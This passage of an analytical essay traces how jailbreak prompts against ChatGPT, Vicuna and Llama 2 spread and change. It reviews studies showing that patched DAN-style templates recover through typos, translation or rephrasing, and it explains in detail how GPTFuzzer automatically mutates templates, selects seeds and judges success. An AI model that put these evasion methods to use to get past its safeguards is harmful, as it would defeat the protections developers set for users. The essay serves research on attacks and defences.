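The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 made little difference to these prompts, but the version released on 6 November made most of them useless. Of the 55 prompts from large groups, 70.9% now had an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.1. Requests without any jailbreak still succeeded 41.6% of the time, almost the same as before, so adding a well-known jailbreak now worked less well than asking directly. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside one of the templates that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The refusal to do simple sums is good evidence that something was reacting to the template rather than the request.

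Before the update, prompts from the large groups did slightly better on average than the others. Afterwards they did slightly worse. Biologists use the term negative frequency-dependent selection for cases where a type does worse as it becomes more common, for example because predators learn to look for it. Something similar may have happened here, since a developer who collects jailbreaks from public sites will come across the most widely shared ones first. The difference in averages is small, though, and the two samples weren't matched in any way. (The smaller groups' higher best score is weaker evidence still, because 129 prompts offer more chances of finding an exceptional one than 55 do.)

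If this is right, a prompt's past popularity can make it less likely to work, and a ranking by total votes may lead users to the prompts that developers are most likely to block. It would also explain why the Discord users wanted to keep their prompts private.

The safeguard was easy to weaken by altering the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues translated them into Chinese and back, had a language model rephrase them, or introduced random typing errors. For the most effective prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.477 to 0.517 with errors in 1% of its words, to 0.778 with errors in 5% and to 0.857 with errors in 10%. The average ASR across all the prompts was much lower, rising from 0.103 to 0.388 with errors in 5% of the words but only to 0.279 with errors in 10%. One possible reason is that a prompt needs enough changes to escape recognition, but few enough that the model can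 still follow the instructions.

These errors were made without any understanding of why the prompt had failed. On average, it took seven to ten altered copies to find one that scored higher than the original, and two to three for the most effective prompts. At least in this case, blind changes followed by selection were enough to recover some of the effectiveness the prompts had lost in the update. The case was favourable because the prompts had worked well until recently and the main obstacle was probably that they were now being recognised. Shawn Shan, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago who studies attacks on AI models, told Science News Explores that developers can't really predict how attackers will change their strategy in response to a patch.

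### How individuals revise a failed prompt

Yu and colleagues, who classified the 448 online prompts discussed earlier, also watched 92 people try to write jailbreaks from scratch, to see the failures that online collections leave out. All 92 had used ChatGPT before. Yu and colleagues call half of them novices, who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and the other half experts, who rated theirs at 6 or above. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and 23 could not.

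All of them had the task of getting GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They saw no example jailbreaks, could not talk to one another, and could make as many attempts as they liked. They had to start a new conversation for each attempt so that earlier messages wouldn't affect the result. Annotators then scored each response from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer).

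Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts began by simply making the request, and all of these attempts failed. Twenty-one novices then tried small changes, such as adding an instruction to override the restrictions, which also failed. Because the refusals were identical, the novices couldn't tell whether a change had brought them closer, the same problem AFL had with the password check. People who got further usually switched to a different approach, such as giving a harmless-sounding reason for the request or setting up a role.

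The experts mostly started from what they already knew. Forty-one of them imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same stated purposes and character names, such as DAN. The experts generally got more detailed answers than the novices and succeeded more often over the whole session.

But the novices' prompts were more varied, and Yu and colleagues suggest that examples influenced them less. Some novices claimed that answering the request would protect somebody from harm, a justification missing from the earlier classification. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. This is a small example of the trade-off between exploitation and exploration, in which people who knew the existing prompts used them effectively, while some of the new ideas came from people who didn't know them. An online community made up only of experienced copiers might lose some of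 that variety.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.12). ChatGPT refused the nine people who asked it to write a whole jailbreak, but asking for part of one, such as a plausible excuse, worked better. One participant manually ran the kind of loop used in automated search, passing ChatGPT's drafts to the target model and returning the target's responses to ChatGPT so that it could revise the next draft.

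Yu and colleagues then built a program to do much the same thing, and gave it 766 of the participants' failed prompts. It repeatedly rewrote each prompt, had a second model score the response, and used the score to guide the next change. Within 100 interactions, it got a fake news story from 729 of them (95%). The 37 that still failed were short requests from the early stage of people's attempts. This shows that a failed prompt is often a usable starting point, but with up to 100 attempts, some prompts might have succeeded through repetition alone. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

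Participants rated their own expertise, and the study used one request and one model. They also couldn't see or copy each other's successes, so the results describe how individuals vary prompts but not how a community selects among them.

### What happened to the places where people shared prompts

The venues have changed a great deal since these studies. Reddit and Discord once supplied most of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month, but from September 2023 websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75% of them. Jailbreak Chat is now available only as archived copies. Shen and colleagues report no updates to the site after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues describe it as maintained into 2024.

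The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the forum had grown to more than 229,000 members by 18 December 2025, when Reddit banned it under a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. The same article describes new terms of service at X, formerly Twitter, which from 15 January 2026 prohibit jailbreaking and allow the company to close the accounts of people who do it.

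According to PiunikaWeb, many of the forum's users moved to Discord, and some began posting their prompts on decentralised platforms. Discord servers can require an invitation, and prompts there have no public vote count. If new jailbreaks spread as the "Anarchy" prompts did, they may now circulate for months before researchers or developers see them on the open web.

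## Is this evolution or deliberate design?

Evolution by selection doesn't require genes, or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Differing success: some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Inheritance: the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

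While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers new versions. Lewontin didn't specify how offspring come to resemble their parents, and wrote that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance. He didn't require a struggle over scarce resources either. When two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs if one divides faster. Prompts could therefore evolve even if the spread of one didn't slow the spread of others.

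For Lewontin, fitness concerns survival and reproduction, so the fittest prompt is the one that people copy most. In a search program, fitness is whatever score the programmer chose, usually some measure of how well the prompt works. A funny prompt from a well-known account could be copied widely even if it works badly.

### How well prompt sharing meets the conditions

Jailbreak prompts clearly vary, even among the DAN prompts. Some also seem to succeed more than others, since the large groups that Shen and colleagues found lasted about five times as long as the smaller ones. This difference counts as selection only if it depends at least partly on the prompts themselves. A prompt that spreads because somebody posted it on a busy day passes no advantage to its next version. Prompts from the large and small groups had similar average success rates on GPT-3.5 in 2023, so effectiveness can't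 explain much of the difference in how far they spread.

Inheritance is the hardest condition to check, though people certainly copied wording. Piet and colleagues found a few stock phrases typical of reusable jailbreaks, including one near the end about whether the model has understood. A search for such phrases found 318 likely jailbreaks. Of these, 223 were genuine, about a quarter of the 866 reusable templates they identified in total.

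The third condition is about success, though, so shared wording isn't enough to establish it. To test it, a researcher would need to know which prompt each user started from, then check whether frequently copied prompts had descendants that were also copied frequently. Shen and colleagues recorded dates and accounts, but they grouped prompts by similar text, which doesn't identify anyone's starting point.

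### The case for design

Users often had reasons for their changes. For example, some noticed that certain words made ChatGPT drop the DAN role, so they removed those words. A biological mutation, by contrast, does not arise because of the problem it happens to solve.

People could also borrow an idea without copying any text. Most of the experienced participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment imitated existing jailbreaks, presumably from memory, since they saw no examples. Someone who remembers that a role-play prompt worked can write a new one that may share hardly a sentence with the original.

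Users also wanted different things from their prompts. Piet and colleagues excluded single-purpose role-play stories, and the first 1,036 they excluded all came from FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues found that over 22% of responses to prompts in the "Toxic" group counted as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the "Basic" DAN group. Users who wrote the "Toxic" prompts had asked for swearing in every sentence, so by their standards the prompts worked. A search program scores every candidate with the same test, but these users each applied their own, so no single score can show whether the prompts were improving. This could still be evolution, because Lewontin allows success to depend on the environment.

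### How theories of cultural evolution deal with insight

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that even insight rests on trial and error, which he called blind variation and selective retention. He called an idea blind if the person producing it doesn't know in advance whether it will work, even if the idea isn't random. Somebody who seems to go straight to a solution may be using knowledge gained from earlier failures, or trying out possibilities in their head and discarding most of them. This seems a reasonable description of an experienced jailbreaker, but the theory is hard to test because a supporter can attribute any first-time success to trials that nobody saw.

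Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory of cultural evolution includes deliberate improvement, which they call guided variation. People learn something from others, improve it through their own experience and pass on the improved version. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of fish hooks, which fishermen adapt to the local fish partly by trial and error and partly by imagining how a different size or shape would work.

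Guided variation and selection can produce the same improvement, but selection works only when different versions already exist. Suppose 100 people use the same template and an update stops it from working. Selection has no effect until somebody changes the template, while a person who works out why it failed can improve it immediately.

A formula that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. Let z be a prompt's success rate, w the number of copies people make of it, and Δz the average difference between those copies and the original. Then

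change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies, Cov is the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) and E is the average over all the original prompts. The first term is the gain from copying better prompts more often. The second is the gain from editing. Here it is for four harmless templates, with invented figures.

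| Template | Success rate | Copies | Success rate of the edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's cook | 40% | 2 | 50% and 45% |
| Poet | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Gardener | 20% | 1 | 25% |
| Sailor | 10% | 0 | none |

The originals average 25%. If people had copied them unchanged, the four copies would average (40 + 40 + 30 + 20) / 4 = 32.5%, so selection contributes 7.5 percentage points. The edited copies average 37.5%, so editing adds another 5 points.

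Those 5 points can't be credited to insight alone, because people mostly post the edits that worked. Blind changes to something that works usually do harm, but a user who tries twenty arbitrary changes and shares the best one will raise the second term as much as a user who understood the problem. Measuring insight would require the unpublished failures as well.

### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more basic problem in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He was criticizing the theory that ideas are "memes", units of culture that copy themselves from mind to mind much as genes pass from parent to child. One thing can cause another that is nearly identical to it without the second being a copy. For real inheritance, the second must also get from the first the information that makes them similar. Contagious laughter fails this test because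 one person's laugh sets off another's, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

Claidière and colleagues (Sperber among them) give a more everyday example. A lecturer misspells a word on the board, and a student taking notes writes it correctly, reconstructing it from her own knowledge. If everyone does this, the correct spelling stays common even though nobody is copying faithfully. Claidière and colleagues call such a stable end point an attractor.

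They use a small model to show that an attractor can win without being better at reproducing itself. In the model, an English-speaking community borrows the Latin word "data" and pronounces it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of a pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one in the next round. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because learners adjust it to fit English, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" starts from almost nothing, reaches 86% of uses and stays there, even though each "dar-ta" leads to more new uses in total (9, compared with 5.1).

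Something similar could explain why so many jailbreaks use role-play. People already know how to write a character, so many who hear that someone got past ChatGPT's refusals may write one themselves, whatever kind of prompt that person used. Role-play would then be common because it comes easily to people, whether or not it works better than the alternatives.

*The Trouble with Memes* presents accurate copying as the exception in culture, but pasting a prompt copies every word of it. Sperber's objection is therefore weak against lineages of wording and much stronger against lineages of techniques, which people can rebuild from a description. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe the wider dispute similarly, as a disagreement about how far people preserve what they receive and how far they recreate it.

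### Why similar text doesn't prove descent

Two prompts can be alike because one writer copied the other, because both copied a third, or because both were solving the same problem. A similarity score measures how much of the text matches, but not how surprising the match is.

Suppose two templates both cast the model as a ship's cook, and both misspell "galley" as "galely". If 60% of copied templates would keep the cook and 20% of independent writers would also think of one, a shared cook is 60/20 = 3 times as likely under copying as under independent writing. If half of all copies would keep the misspelling but only one independent writer in 5,000 would make it, a shared misspelling is 0.5/0.0002 = 2,500 times as likely under copying. A similarity score could easily give the cook more weight, because the cook takes up more of the text.

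Even identical wording can have separate origins. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied posts that people copied on Facebook. One post asked each person to add their place of birth. Many people come from the same large cities, so they produced identical posts without copying the birthplace from one another.

Discussion can have a similar effect. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) describe a program that flagged two students' programming assignments as unusually alike, although their instructor could see no sign of copying. Given immunity from punishment, the students said they had discussed the problem and how to approach it, but had not otherwise worked together. Two people who discuss jailbreaks on Discord and then write their own could also produce similar prompts without copying.

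### What the chain letters recorded

Bennett and colleagues mainly studied 33 versions of a chain letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised good luck to people who passed it on and misfortune to those who didn't. Most versions were faded photocopies of typed pages. Bennett and colleagues think people photocopied each version until it was hard to read, and then somebody retyped it and introduced new mistakes. Across the collection, the letter has 15 different titles, and its supposed original author has 25 different names.

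A standard method from genetics, which lines up matching passages in order, had trouble with two letters whose sentences were in a different order. Without those two, it still wrongly grouped three letters that were merely short. Bennett and colleagues instead used a file-compression program, which saves space by storing repeated material only once. If C(x) is the compressed size of letter x and C(xy) is the size of two letters compressed together, their measure is

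relatedness = (C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)) / C(xy).

The compression-based similarity score is 0 for letters with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Two letters that compress to 800 bytes each and 1,000 together score (1,600 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.6. Moving a paragraph barely changes the score, whereas edit distance counts the move as a deletion and an insertion. But a short prompt pasted whole into a much longer one would still score low.

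Bennett and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of letters and used the results to build a family tree. Letters with the same unusual details nearly always fell on the same branch. One such detail, a sum of money, seems to have changed from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then to $7,755. In another, a general who "lost his life" became a man who "lost his wife", and "before his death" became "before her death", so somebody had changed the pronoun to fit the first change. Unfamiliar names changed most, and the parts that kept the letter in circulation didn't change at all.

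The DAN prompts have a similar pattern. The number of points and the character's name vary, while the phrases Shen and colleagues found most widely shared in the "Basic" group are about not having to follow the rules. This fits selection, since a prompt that lost those phrases might stop working and disappear, but it fits design equally well, since users could see which phrases mattered.

One chain letter appears to combine two earlier versions. It contains a story about a woman's car that otherwise appears only on a newer branch of the letters' family tree, but it also has a sum of money and a form of the general's name from older letters. Bennett and colleagues conclude that somebody probably had two versions at hand while writing it or a closely related letter. This is better evidence of recombination than two prompts that both contain a role and an encoding, because two people are unlikely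 to invent the same arbitrary details. The evidence on dates is weaker, because only 14 of the letters were dated and Bennett and colleagues had to choose where the tree began.

### What Facebook's records add

Adamic and colleagues knew when posts were made and who was friends with whom. They studied Facebook posts from April 2009 to October 2011, when people spread a message by copying and pasting it into their own status because the site had no "share" button yet. Their data cover 4,087 memes (here, families of similar posts) and more than 460 million individual posts.

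For each post, the researchers chose as its parent the earlier post of the same meme by a friend that had the most similar text, or the most recent one if several tied. They counted a post as an exact copy if its text was identical to a friend's earlier post, and as a mutation otherwise. In a meme about paying for health care, 11% of copies introduced a change, and one early version was copied exactly more than 470,000 times. This method still infers the parent, but only from friends, whose posts the user could plausibly have seen.

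The popularity of different versions was extremely uneven. Adamic and colleagues compared it with the Yule process, a model in which every post is equally likely to be copied and a fixed proportion of copies contain a change. No version is better than any other. When changes are very rare, the share of versions with exactly y copies approaches

1 / (y × (y + 1)).

In this model, half of all versions have one copy and one in 1,000 has at least 1,000 copies, purely because of luck and an early start. The real figures for most of the memes were close to the model's, so uneven popularity among jailbreaks is poor evidence that users were selecting the better ones.

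Knowing which post each one was copied from made a large difference to the analysis. The model predicts that memes with more changes should have less uneven popularity. Among memes where at least 90% of posts followed a friend's post, the correlation between changes and unevenness was −0.97. Where fewer than half did, many people had probably copied from somewhere else, and the correlation weakened to −0.60. Jailbreaks that move between Reddit, Discord and websites are more like the second case.

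Adamic and colleagues found signs of selection as well as luck. Versions with the words "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many copies on average as other versions of the same memes. Versions with a prediction that most people "won't" copy the post but a few better people "will" averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 overall. This phrasing appeared in 144 memes, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had used it in another meme or had a friend who had. People also joined whole memes together, and one of these hybrids had more than 10,000 exact copies. Versions that accidentally included text from Facebook's buttons were a quarter as popular as those without it.

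Many of the changes were deliberate. Users turned the health-care post, which had spread mainly among liberals, into jokes about beer and into versions opposing the government's reforms. The opposing versions spread mainly among conservatives. Adamic and colleagues acknowledge that people can design changes to spread, which has no equivalent in biology. Once posted, those changes still had to compete for copies, so design and selection both shaped the same posts.

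*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) argues that copying and pasting no longer makes sense as a model of social networks, because people now press "share". This change affects jailbreaks less, because a user still has to copy the prompt into a chatbot and can edit it while doing so.

### Which observations would help to decide

These two studies suggest which observations in a collection of jailbreaks would support copying and selection, which would support design, and which few would distinguish inherited wording from a shared idea.

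| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The same odd typing error in many prompts | Copied wording, since independent writers rarely make the same slip |
| Arbitrary details from two older prompts in one new prompt | Recombination of text |
| Parts that do nothing but persist through many versions | Copying without understanding which parts matter |
| Dated parent and child posts in which the better parents have more children | Selection |
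| Edits that usually help, with the failed attempts included | Insight |
| New prompts that use the same technique in unconnected places, with no shared wording | Independent invention, or an idea that spread by description |

A typing error shows that somebody copied the text, but not why they chose that prompt. Useless parts reveal more about the users' understanding. The best way to find them is to trace a part back to the version that introduced it, then test later versions with and without it. The test has to use the model available at the time, because a part that does nothing today may have been essential before an update.

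## How did GPTFuzzer automate the process?

Users left few records of their failed prompts, or of which prompt each new one came from. A program that generates its own prompts can record both. GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues built in 2023, starts from jailbreak templates that people posted online, has a language model alter them, and keeps the altered versions that work. (This is not the Yu whose team watched 92 people write jailbreaks.)

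Yu and colleagues wanted to automate template writing because updates kept breaking the human-written templates. They tested 77 of these with 100 questions on two versions of GPT-3.5. On the March 2023 version, an average of 51.55 templates worked for each question, an average attack success rate (ASR) of 67%. On the June version, an average of 22.38 worked, or 29%. Shen and colleagues had found almost no change between the same two versions, but they used different prompts, requests and judging methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. In one case, adding text to the start of a template that had stopped working made it work again, which suggested altering old templates instead of inventing new ones.

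### The loop

GPTFuzzer repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a pool of 77 human-written templates, the seeds.
2. Choose one template from the pool.
3. Have a language model change it in one of five ways.
4. Put a test question into the new template and send it to the target model.
5. Have a judge decide whether the response counts as a successful jailbreak.
6. If it does, add the new template to the pool. If not, discard it.
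7. Return to step 2, until the limit on queries to the target runs out.

The seeds came from the 78 prompts that Liu and colleagues had collected from the Jailbreak Chat website, starting in February 2023. They took every prompt that met their criteria, regardless of how users had voted on it, so GPTFuzzer's starting pool included both successful and failed prompts from users' own remixing.

Yu and colleagues required each template to work with any question without further editing. This ruled out one kind of prompt that splits the question into pieces, because someone would have to split each question by hand. They also rewrote templates that needed several messages to use only one, so each test took a single query.

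GPTFuzzer's loop is closer to that of AFL, the software fuzzer, than to a standard genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm usually replaces weak members of its population, while GPTFuzzer never removes a template from its pool. Instead, it selects templates when deciding whether to add a new one to the pool, and again when choosing which one to alter next.

GPTFuzzer tests each new template on many questions, usually 100, and scores it by the share that succeed, because a single refusal doesn't show how close a template came to working. A template that works on only three questions still joins the pool. Testing each template on 100 questions uses many queries, so a limit of 50,000 allows only 500 new templates. The program can also work on one question at a time. Each response is then either a success or a failure, and the search stops at the first success.

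### Five ways to change a template

AFL changes its inputs by altering bits and bytes, which would turn a written prompt into nonsense. GPTFuzzer instead uses ChatGPT to make the changes, with a separate instruction for each of five operators. The examples here start from "Answer as a retired ship's cook would: [request]".

| Operator | What it does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a template in a similar style with different content | Answer as a retired lighthouse keeper would: [request] |
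| Crossover | Blends two templates into one | Answer as a retired ship's cook would, in a four-line poem: [request] |
| Expand | Adds sentences at the beginning | The ship is in port and the galley is quiet. Answer as a retired ship's cook would: [request] |
| Shorten | Condenses the text but keeps its meaning | As a ship's cook: [request] |
| Rephrase | Rewords every sentence but keeps its meaning | How would a retired ship's cook reply to this? [request] |

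ChatGPT's output is partly random at the setting Yu and colleagues used, so the same operator can produce many different versions of one template. ChatGPT didn't always follow instructions, and the researchers scored samples of its output from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (exactly what they asked for). Adding text at the beginning averaged 2.60, but inserting it elsewhere averaged 0.23, so the "expand" operator adds text only at the beginning. Of the five operators, crossover had the lowest average, at 1.63.

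Crossover in genetic algorithms cuts strings at random points, so it is more likely to separate parts that lie far apart. In GPTFuzzer, ChatGPT performs the crossover and can combine a character from one template with a format from another, wherever they appear in the text. But it may drop whatever made a template work, because its instructions don't identify the important parts.

Those instructions contain only the template or templates to be changed, not the target's response, the score or any earlier failures. ChatGPT can make changes that read well, but it has little information about why the target refuses, so most of the direction has to come from selection. By contrast, the participant who passed the target's responses back to ChatGPT by hand gave it information it could use to identify what had gone wrong.

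### How it chooses the next seed

The simplest methods of choosing a seed are to pick one at random or to go through the pool in order, which programmers call round-robin. Both spend as many queries on poor templates as on good ones. A third method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets how much weight the program gives to trying neglected seeds. The first term favours seeds that have earned high rewards (exploitation), and the second favours seeds that have rarely been chosen (exploration).

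Suppose that N = 50 and c = 0.5. One seed has an average reward of 0.30 after 20 tries, and another has an average of 0.10 after two. Their scores are

0.30 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 50 / 21) = 0.605

0.10 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 50 / 3) = 0.907

so the program picks the second seed, although it has done worse so far. Two tries are weak evidence that a seed is bad. If its average stays at 0.10, and we ignore the rest of the pool, the program will pick it five times in a row before returning to the first.

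UCB can still concentrate on the descendants of one early success. To solve this, Yu and colleagues use MCTS-Explore, a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which is best known from programs that play board games. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the 77 human-written templates just below the root and each successful new template below the one it came from. The program starts at the root and moves down one level at a time, always to the child with the highest score. The scoring formula is the same as before, except that N now counts visits to the parent.

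Ordinary MCTS continues down the tree until it reaches a template with no children, so once a template had a successful child, the program could never alter it again, however good it was. MCTS-Explore gives the program a small chance of stopping at each level and using the template it has reached. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work under a new name, sets this chance at 10%.

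The second change reduces the credit for long lineages. When a new template has a score above zero, each template on the path leading to it receives

reward = max(score − α × path length, β),

where the path runs from the root to the chosen seed and includes both. In the 2024 version, α is 0.1 and β, the minimum reward, is 0.2. Suppose a new template works on 60 of 100 questions. If it came directly from a human-written seed, the path length is 2 and the reward is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If its parent lies three generations further down, the path length is 5 and the formula gives 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which the minimum raises to 0.20. The longer lineage gets half as much credit for the same result, so the program is more likely to try another branch next time.

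Because of the minimum reward, a new template made directly from a human-written seed earns 0.20 whether it works on one question or on 40, which hides much of the difference between weak templates and fairly good ones. This may not matter much in practice, because Yu and colleagues found that results were fairly stable when they varied β between 0 and 0.5.

### What the seeds could already do

Before running the search, Yu and colleagues measured how well the 77 human-written templates worked by themselves. They used two metrics throughout. Top-1 ASR is the success rate of the best template, and Top-5 ASR is the share of questions for which at least one of the five best templates works.

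| Target model (2023) | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR | Questions that any template solved | Templates that solved none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 100 of 100 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 100 of 100 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20% | 47% | 54 of 100 | 47 |

The user-written prompts already worked so well on ChatGPT that an automated search had almost nothing left to improve. They also did very well on Vicuna, an open model, but poorly on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's resistance to its more thorough safety training. That seems a better explanation than the prompts having been written for ChatGPT, since they weren't written for Vicuna either. The researchers used Llama 2 for most of their later tests because it left room for improvement.

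### Whether the choice of seed mattered

To compare the selection methods, Yu and colleagues ran the program with all 77 seeds, 100 questions and 50,000 queries, changing only how it chose the next template. In the 2024 version, they repeated the test on 100 questions on which every seed had failed, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Selection method | Top-1 ASR, 2023 | Top-5 ASR, 2023 | Top-1 ASR, 2024 | Top-5 ASR, 2024 |
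|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary MCTS | not tested | not tested | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |

Favouring successful templates made the largest difference. UCB, which does this, beat random choice by almost 20 percentage points in both tests. MCTS-Explore added only four or five more, and the size of that advantage is uncertain because the full program's top-1 ASR had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Ordinary MCTS did slightly worse than UCB, which suggests that any gain came from MCTS-Explore's two changes and not from the family tree.

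Even the random version does some selection, because it discards new templates that solve no questions. The test therefore measures only how much it helps to choose parents by their success. Measuring the effect of selection as a whole would require a version that also kept those templates.

Comparing the 60% with the seeds' own 20% is also slightly unfair. The 60% is for the best of about 500 new templates, scored on the same questions that the search used to find it, while the 20% is for the best of only 77. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this sort of problem to judging two treatments by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other. The label "Top-1" can also mislead, because they use it for the best of several responses to one prompt, not for the best template. Still, luck from having more candidates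 can hardly explain a gap of 40 points.

### Starting from templates that had failed

Yu and colleagues also tested how much the search depended on good seeds by running each of two experiments with different sets of seeds. In the first, they gave the program up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions that no human-written template had gotten Llama 2 to answer. In the second, they ran it on all 100 questions together.

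| Seeds | Resistant questions solved | Average queries per question | Top-1 ASR, 100 questions | Top-5 ASR, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five best | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 30 that had solved at least one question | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 47 that had solved none | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

In the first experiment, a small set of good seeds worked best. With 77 seeds, 500 queries allow only six or seven changes to each, and most of those go to templates that had never worked on Llama 2. With five seeds, 500 queries allow 100 changes to each, and the program needed an average of only 22 queries in total.

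In this experiment, the search for each question stopped at the first success, so every new template before that had failed and none had joined the pool. The seeds' average rewards were therefore all zero, and the program had no way to distinguish good seeds from bad ones. Unless the pool carried over from one question to the next, which Yu and colleagues don't mention, every successful template was one change away from a human-written one. The results are good evidence that the human-written templates were valuable starting points, but they can't show that improvements build up over generations.

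In the second experiment, the search started from the 47 templates that had solved nothing and found five that together solved 93 of the 100 questions. Because they missed at most seven questions, these five must have solved at least 39 of the 46 resistant ones. When the search started from the same 47 templates but worked on one question at a time, it had solved only 21.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger query limit helped compensate for poor seeds, but 50,000 queries over 100 questions is 500 per question, the same maximum as before. A more likely reason is that a template that worked on any of the 100 questions stayed in the pool, so the program could take one that worked on an easy question and improve it for harder ones. The 2023 results don't include repeat runs, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the gap between 21 and at least 39 is large.

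Yu and colleagues tried the same thing on the other two models. Only three of the human-written templates had failed completely on ChatGPT, and the program used them to produce a template that worked on all 100 questions. On Vicuna only one had failed completely, and the best template the program produced from it worked on about 40% of the questions. With only one seed, crossover had no second template to work with until a new template succeeded.

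The 2024 version gives a firmer estimate for the search on one question at a time. Yu and colleagues used all 77 seeds and 100 questions that none of the seeds could solve. Over five runs, they found a working template for an average of about 97 questions on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama 2. The search took an average of 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama 2, and they estimated the price at about five or six US cents per question.

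### How the judge worked

All of these results depend on the judge. Checking tens of thousands of responses by hand would be too slow, so Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model that can run on a researcher's own computer, to judge them. Before training it, they decided to count a response as a refusal if the target took on the role in the template but declined to give the forbidden content, and as a jailbreak if it gave the content along with a warning.

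Yu and colleagues put all 100 questions into all 77 templates, sent them to ChatGPT and labelled the 7,700 responses by hand. They report that this took four researchers about three days, and that the researchers voted on difficult cases. They trained RoBERTa on 80% of the labelled responses and tested it on the other 1,540, which were responses to 20 questions that weren't in the training data.

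| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks it recognised | Refusals it counted as jailbreaks | Time for 1,540 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes 15 seconds |
| List of refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes 21 seconds |

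These figures imply that about 35% of the test responses were jailbreaks. A judge that labeled every response a refusal would have been right about 65% of the time, and the phrase list and moderation filter did only slightly better. The phrase list treated a response as a refusal if it contained an apology or a word such as "illegal", so it probably missed many answers that came with a warning. A phrase list tested in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) made the opposite mistake, counting 53.2% of unsuccessful attempts as successes.

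### Why its mistakes can misdirect the search

Even a small error rate can cause serious problems when real successes are rare. Suppose only ten of the target's 1,000 responses are real jailbreaks. At the error rates in the table, RoBERTa would correctly label about nine of them and mislabel about 27 of the 990 refusals as jailbreaks. If each response came from a different template, about three-quarters of the templates added to the pool would be useless. The program would then use queries on altered versions of them, whose responses might be mislabelled too. False negatives are also harmful because they remove templates that work.

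*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes two ways an attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes. The attack can use the judge's verdicts to guide its search, or it can make so many attempts that the judge eventually labels a harmless response as harmful. GPTFuzzer does both, although it wasn't among the five attacks in that study. The study compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that several judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another judge had already labeled every response in this sample as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals and was harder to judge than usual.

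GPTFuzzer's results show that its judge was usually more accurate on Llama 2's refusals than the 2.7% error rate suggests. When the search started from failed seeds, 25 questions remained unsolved after 500 attempts each. If the judge had mistaken 2.7% of refusals for successes, the chance of 500 refusals producing no false success would have been about one in a million.

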